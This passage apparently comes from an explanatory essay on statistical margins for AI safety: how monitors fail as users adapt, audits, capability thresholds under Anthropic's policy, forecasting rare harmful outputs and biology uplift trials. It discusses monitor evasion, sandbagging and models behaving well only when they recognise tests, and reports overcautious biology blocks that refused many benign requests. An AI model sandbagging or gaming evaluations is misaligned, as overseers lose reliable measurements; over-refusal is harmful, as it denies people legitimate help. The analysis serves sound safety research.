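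In the review example, suppose users adapt and the miss rate rises from 5% to 50%. Reviewers then find 50 harmful transcripts a day instead of 95. They would find about the same number if the miss rate had stayed at 5% and the number of attacks had almost halved. A developer who looks only at flagged transcripts could easily think a failing monitor was working.

### Recalibrating on fresh data

The obvious response is to recalibrate often. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) adds a small model that estimates whether a safety classifier's decisions are correct. Without any change to the classifier, this small model caught up to 81% of the unsafe content the classifier had missed. In a simulated deployment, it detected all ten attack campaigns, each involving a type of harm absent from its training. Updating the small model fixed most of the problems, and the rest required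 retraining the classifier.

Fresh labels must, however, include harmful transcripts the monitor missed. Suppose a developer recalibrates each month using only the harmful transcripts that reviewers found, all of which scored above the old threshold. The new threshold, which allows 5% of them to be missed, will be higher. Even if attacks never change, the share caught falls from 95% to about 90% after the first recalibration and to about 57% after ten, although the monitor appears to meet its 5% limit every month.

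Developers can also use unlabeled inputs to watch for changes. Leong compared the distribution of recent scores with that of earlier scores and detected 86.8% of the changes, after about 40 inputs on average. But the test switched from harmless inputs to mostly harmful ones. If one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, a window of 100 transcripts has only a 1% chance of containing a harmful one, so this method would not detect a rise in misses like the one in the example.

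Correcting the threshold without labels is even harder. Leong tried reweighting the calibration cases to match new traffic, as researchers did for flash floods in Texas. For three of four classifiers, all the weights came out equal, so the correction had no effect. Leong remeasured coverage on only one type of change, where simplifying the data before reweighting raised it by 20 to 33 percentage points for two classifiers.

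*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a more drastic option, a monitor that checks a stream of prompts for a new source of attacks. After an alarm, it sends every later prompt to stricter review. This protects against the new source, but in the review example it would raise the workload from 20,000 transcripts a day to a million.

In robotics, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, use a conformal bound to decide when a backup controller should take over. The takeovers change where the robot goes, which breaks exchangeability, so they rerun the complete system and recalibrate on the new runs. A developer could likewise collect attacks against the monitor already in use and recalibrate on them. But users, unlike a robot's surroundings, keep adapting after the second calibration.

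### Preparing for worse than average

As with the landslide margins, the ordinary guarantee holds only on average across calibration sets. Tabbara and colleagues give the distribution of the true miss rate for a single calibration set of independent cases. With 200 harmful transcripts and the 10th lowest score as the threshold, there is a 45% chance that the true miss rate is above 5%. A developer who wants at least 90% confidence that it is below 5% should use the 6th lowest score instead. For a 0.1% limit, the same confidence requires at least 2,302 harmful transcripts, compared with 999 for the average guarantee.

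This stricter rule protects against an unlucky calibration set, but not against new attacks. For those, the developer can assume that a share ε of future harmful transcripts will be of a new kind that the monitor misses completely. If it misses a share a of the familiar kinds, then

overall miss rate = ε + (1 − ε) × a

If ε is 2%, the developer has to limit a to about 3% to keep the overall rate at 5%. With 200 transcripts, this also means using the 6th lowest score. If ε is above 5%, no limit on familiar attacks is strict enough, and the developer can meet the target only by flagging everything. Nobody knows ε in advance, but stating an assumed value would show how much change the guarantee can withstand.

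Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, build in a similar allowance. They limit the probability of harm, for example to harmful outputs in under 1% of cases, and deliberately overestimate that probability. The overestimate is larger when the labelled data cover the possible cases poorly, so the system can be less cautious with better data. Their proof that more data improve the trade-off between safety and performance still assumes that the data come from the same distribution as future cases.

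### Random audits

Random audits address the missing labels by having people read a random sample of the transcripts that the monitor did not flag. This gives an estimate of the true miss rate even if users have adapted, but the sample must be large. In the review example, the monitor passes about 980,000 transcripts a day, five of them harmful, and an audit of 10,000 has only a 5% chance of including any of the five. If the miss rate rose to 50%, the audit would still find no harmful transcripts 60% of the time.

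An audit that finds no harm is therefore weak evidence that the monitor misses little. If people read 10,000 passed transcripts and find no harm, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 290 of the day's passed transcripts were harmful. Since reviewers found 95 harmful transcripts among those flagged, the monitor could be missing as many as 75% of harmful transcripts. To show that it catches at least half, auditors would have to read about 30,000 passed transcripts and find no harm, which is more than the monitor sends to review in a day. They could read 1,000 a day for a month instead, but a recent failure might not show up in a monthly average.

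Auditors can do better by sampling more transcripts that score just below the threshold and giving each one less weight in the estimate. If four of the five missed transcripts were among the 20,000 highest-scoring ones that passed, reading half of those 20,000 would find two on average, compared with 0.05 in a purely random audit of the same size. But users who have adapted to the monitor may produce harmful transcripts with very low scores, so part of the audit must still sample from all traffic.

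## AI capability tests that must rule a danger out

Before releasing an AI system, developers test what it can do, including whether it could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. The dangerous error is to underestimate this capability, because the developer may then release the system without the protections it needs.

Suppose a test is scored from 0 to 100, and experts consider a model dangerous at 50 or above. A new model scores 42, and repeated tests would vary around its true level with a standard deviation of 6 points. A developer who goes by the best estimate would treat the model as safe. A developer who must rule out danger needs evidence that the model is below 50. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 42 + 1.645 × 6, or about 52, which is above the threshold, so this developer would add safeguards.

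The table compares these two rules with a third, under which the developer adds safeguards only after showing with 95% confidence that the model is dangerous.

| What the developer goes by | Score that triggers safeguards | Chance of safeguards, true level 55 | Chance of safeguards, true level 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of danger | 60 | 21% | Under 0.1% |
| Best estimate | 50 | 80% | 5% |
| Proof of safety | 40 | 99% | 49% |

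Under the rule-out standard, the dangerous model almost always gets safeguards, but so does the harmless one about half the time. If better testing reduced the standard deviation to 3 points, the harmless model would get safeguards only 5% of the time. As with the animal experiments behind exposure limits, weak evidence leads to a stricter result, so the developer has a reason to improve the test.

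The 10 points between the trigger and the danger level are a capability buffer, a margin set so that the developer acts before a model becomes dangerous. This buffer covers only random variation in the scores. A full buffer also has to cover better prompts and tools devised after the test, and growth in capability before the next test. Adding the worst cases for all three can make the total stricter than anyone intended, as can happen with stacked safety factors for chemicals.

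An early version of Anthropic's safety policy relied on such a buffer. If a released model turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown, the company would stop supplying it to new customers. Because of the buffer, the company expected that it usually wouldn't need to withdraw the model completely.

### How Anthropic has applied the standard

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

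By May 2025, Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that the company had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed these safeguards, called ASL-3, but applied them anyway. They include classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model. The company said it might remove them if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. It also had to rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.1 has a section called "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations".

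Models soon did too well on the tests for the results to rule out danger. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release that model under ASL-3, but thought the process behind such decisions was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for the next major model.

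Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. The policy recommends that every developer make "a strong argument" that its models will not make such catastrophes significantly more likely, which keeps the burden of proof on the developer. However, Anthropic does not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not.

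Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic seems to apply a different standard to each threshold. In the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, it says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, so it "conservatively" assumes that its models do. For CB-2, it reached a negative conclusion from weaknesses it had observed, including few new ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. That conclusion is closer to a best estimate than to an upper bound. Anthropic partly compensates by restricting access to some biology research capabilities, even though it considers the models below CB-2.

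### What a clean test result allows

Some tests look for harmful outputs instead of measuring a level of skill, and often they find none. If each use has a probability p of producing a harmful output, then n independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this happens only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Tests, all clean | 95% upper bound on the rate | Harmful outputs this allows in a million uses |
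|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true number may be far lower than the one in the last column, but the tests cannot rule out the number in that column. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a developer who ran 1,000 tests would find no harmful outputs 90% of the time, yet a million uses would produce about 100. Finding one harmful output in 1,000 tests would raise the upper bound on the rate only from 0.3% to 0.47%, so finding none is not much stronger evidence than finding one.

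The formula also requires independent tests that resemble real use. Running 100 prompts ten times each does not produce 1,000 independent tests. Suppose 2% of the prompts people use always lead to a harmful output. A sample of 100 prompts has a 13% chance of including none of them, and repeating each prompt does not change that chance. A sample of 1,000 different prompts would almost certainly include some.

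### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

Even a prompt that gets a harmless answer nearly every time can occasionally get a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast what will happen with many more prompts than a developer can test:

1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability p of a harmful output, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities the model assigns to words.
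2. Convert p to the score −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts, such as the worst one in 100,000.

This is an extreme-value method like the one for the Aare, and the straight line corresponds to a tail shape γ of zero. If the fitted line gives the worst prompt in 100 a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 a probability of 10⁻³, the exponent shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 then has a probability of 0.6%, the worst in 100,000 has 2%, and the worst in a million has 5%.

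Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking how to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They also forecast how many prompts would exceed a given probability, and compared both forecasts with those from a bell curve fitted to all the scores. The error factors below are converted from their average errors on a logarithmic scale.

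| | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of the worst prompt that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, worst prompt | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Average error, share of prompts above a given probability | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |

The extreme-value method is much better, and its errors lean towards caution, but its forecasts are still too low 34% of the time. A developer who wants to rule out a danger with 95% confidence needs forecasts that are too low at most 5% of the time. The method gives a cautious best estimate instead of an upper bound, and Jones and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates.

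One option would be to set a conformal margin, treating each substance as one calibration case. The 19 substances are just enough for a finite 95% margin, which would equal the largest shortfall among them. The margin would apply only to new substances that resemble these. The direction of the errors may also depend on the task. When Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to choose between two models for writing attack prompts, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so over longer extrapolations.

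Many small probabilities can also add up. The chance of at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, the full set will produce at least one 63% of the time, even though no single prompt looks dangerous.

The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt. These assumptions are often untrue, as they are for AI monitors. Jones and colleagues also checked the method only on sets of prompts up to 1,000 times the size of the test set, while large AI services handle billions of requests.

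### A trial that found no significant difference

Tests of a model alone don't show how much it would help a person. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

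The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This doesn't prove that AI doesn't help, because the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Ruling out a danger depends on the upper end of the interval, and 2.62 would be too high for a regulator whose limit was a doubling.

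The interval is wide because few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting doubled odds of success. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 1,000 novices for a 90% chance of ruling out a doubled success rate with 95% confidence, even if AI made no difference.

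Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The share of participants who reached a given step was also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis of all five tasks combined estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

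The models are also old, since the trial ran from June to August 2025 and used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only towards the end. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst-case risk from frontier models. Participants also may not have used the models as effectively as they could have, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis.

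Anthropic describes the same difficulty with a long laboratory trial it supported, noting that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. If an old model clearly helps novices, a stronger one probably will too, so evidence of danger stays useful. But a finding that the old model is safe is little evidence that its successors are.

### Tests that make a model look too weak

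A confidence interval accounts for random error but not for bias. If a test draws out only part of what a model can do, running it more often narrows the interval around an estimate that is too low.

Refusals are a common reason that tests underestimate what a model can do. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons scores low on a weapons test, although someone who gets past the refusals could use its full ability. Anthropic therefore ran many of its biology tests on a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training. Even this version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, though the company believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

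A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says one limitation of its misalignment assessment is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Clean tests give weaker bounds when a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 40% of the tests, roughly the rate reported for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, and always behaves well in those. Then 1,000 clean tests count as only 600, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to 0.5%. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean results gives a useful bound.

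Short tests can miss abilities too. The testing organisation METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to study whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research. METR did not intend this work to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic considers the findings consistent with its own conclusion that the model is below the threshold for automating AI research. It bases that conclusion partly on internal measures that "do not show" a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. As in the trial with novices, failing to find an effect does not put an upper bound on it. Anthropic also judges that the model is far from able to replace its researchers, which is more direct evidence.

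### Thresholds without outcomes

Geologists can compare predicted landslide runouts with where past slides stopped, but nobody has a comparable record of AI models that did or did not enable a biological attack. Developers therefore have no calibration set for the thresholds and cannot use conformal methods to set the buffer. They have to rely on experts, who disagree.

Anthropic asked specialists to rate how much Mythos 5.1 helped them design attack scenarios, on a scale from 0 (no more useful than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. The biologists' median rating was 2. No expert has yet given any model a 4. This supports Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2, but the panel is small, so it is weak evidence that no expert would give a 4.

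An exercise on defending crops against an engineered fungus gave a less reassuring result. Five teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with someone skilled in using AI, drew up plans. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests that AI can replace some scarce expertise, which is what the CB-2 threshold concerns. Five teams are too few to show how much, and the teams did not have to carry out their plans.

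Cases of real misuse show that the danger is plausible. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development. Such cases can't be used to calibrate a threshold, because the company knows only about the attempts it detects and doesn't learn what would have happened if it hadn't blocked them.

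A buffer also works only if capabilities grow gradually. In the earlier example, a model that scored 38 would not trigger the safeguards set at 40. If its successor scored 15 points higher, it would be past the danger level of 50 before anyone tested it. Frequent tests during training can catch such a jump, but a buffer sized from past growth may be too small for it. Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its misalignment assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biology threshold, but doubted that the tests would catch a step change in advance.

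Developers can also miss gradual growth if they compare each model only with the one before. Ten successive gains of 2 points would each look small but would together raise the score from 35 to 55. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic notes only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 and also checks whether specific weaknesses remain. The second check is the better safeguard against gradual growth because it does not depend on the previous model's score.

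### What the caution costs

A developer who cannot rule out a danger can still release the model with safeguards, but much of the burden then falls on people with harmless requests. Anthropic tuned the safeguards conservatively for the June 2026 launch of Claude Fable 5 so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly", according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A less capable model answered requests that triggered the safeguards.

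Two months later, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both research and weapons. The size of the cut suggests that most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

Researchers outside the companies can measure how often a model fails to answer benign questions. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests with 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some benign. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the benign prompts at first, then about 57% in early November 2026. Some of these prompts are borderline risky, so the figures don't show how often the model answers everyday biology questions.

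Anthropic's main response is to set different limits for different users. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This reduces unnecessary blocking for users the company has vetted without reducing protection for everyone else, but researchers outside these organisations may still be blocked.

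Caution can also weaken warnings. If a company applies strict safeguards to every model it cannot clear, the public can't tell from the safeguards whether a danger has arrived. Anthropic says its own uncertainty left it with a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act. It could reduce this problem by reporting its best estimate and its upper bound separately, so that readers can tell a danger it has found from one it cannot rule out.

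Anthropic argues that applying the ASL-3 safeguards before they were clearly necessary gave it time to test and refine them. It later judged that their cost to the company had been reasonable.

The argument for erring toward caution is weaker when failing a test means pausing development. If an unprotected dangerous model would do 1,000 units of harm and unnecessary safeguards would do 1 unit, the warning rule for floods implies that the developer should add safeguards once the probability of danger reaches about 0.1%. If the only effective response is a pause, and an unnecessary pause would do 100 units of harm, the threshold rises to about 9%. A 5% chance of danger would therefore justify the safeguards in the first case but not the pause in the second.

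Anthropic's policy has moved in this direction. The company now argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections. If that is right, a pause by one company prevents less harm, which raises the threshold further. Critics could reply that every developer can make the same argument, and then none would pause.
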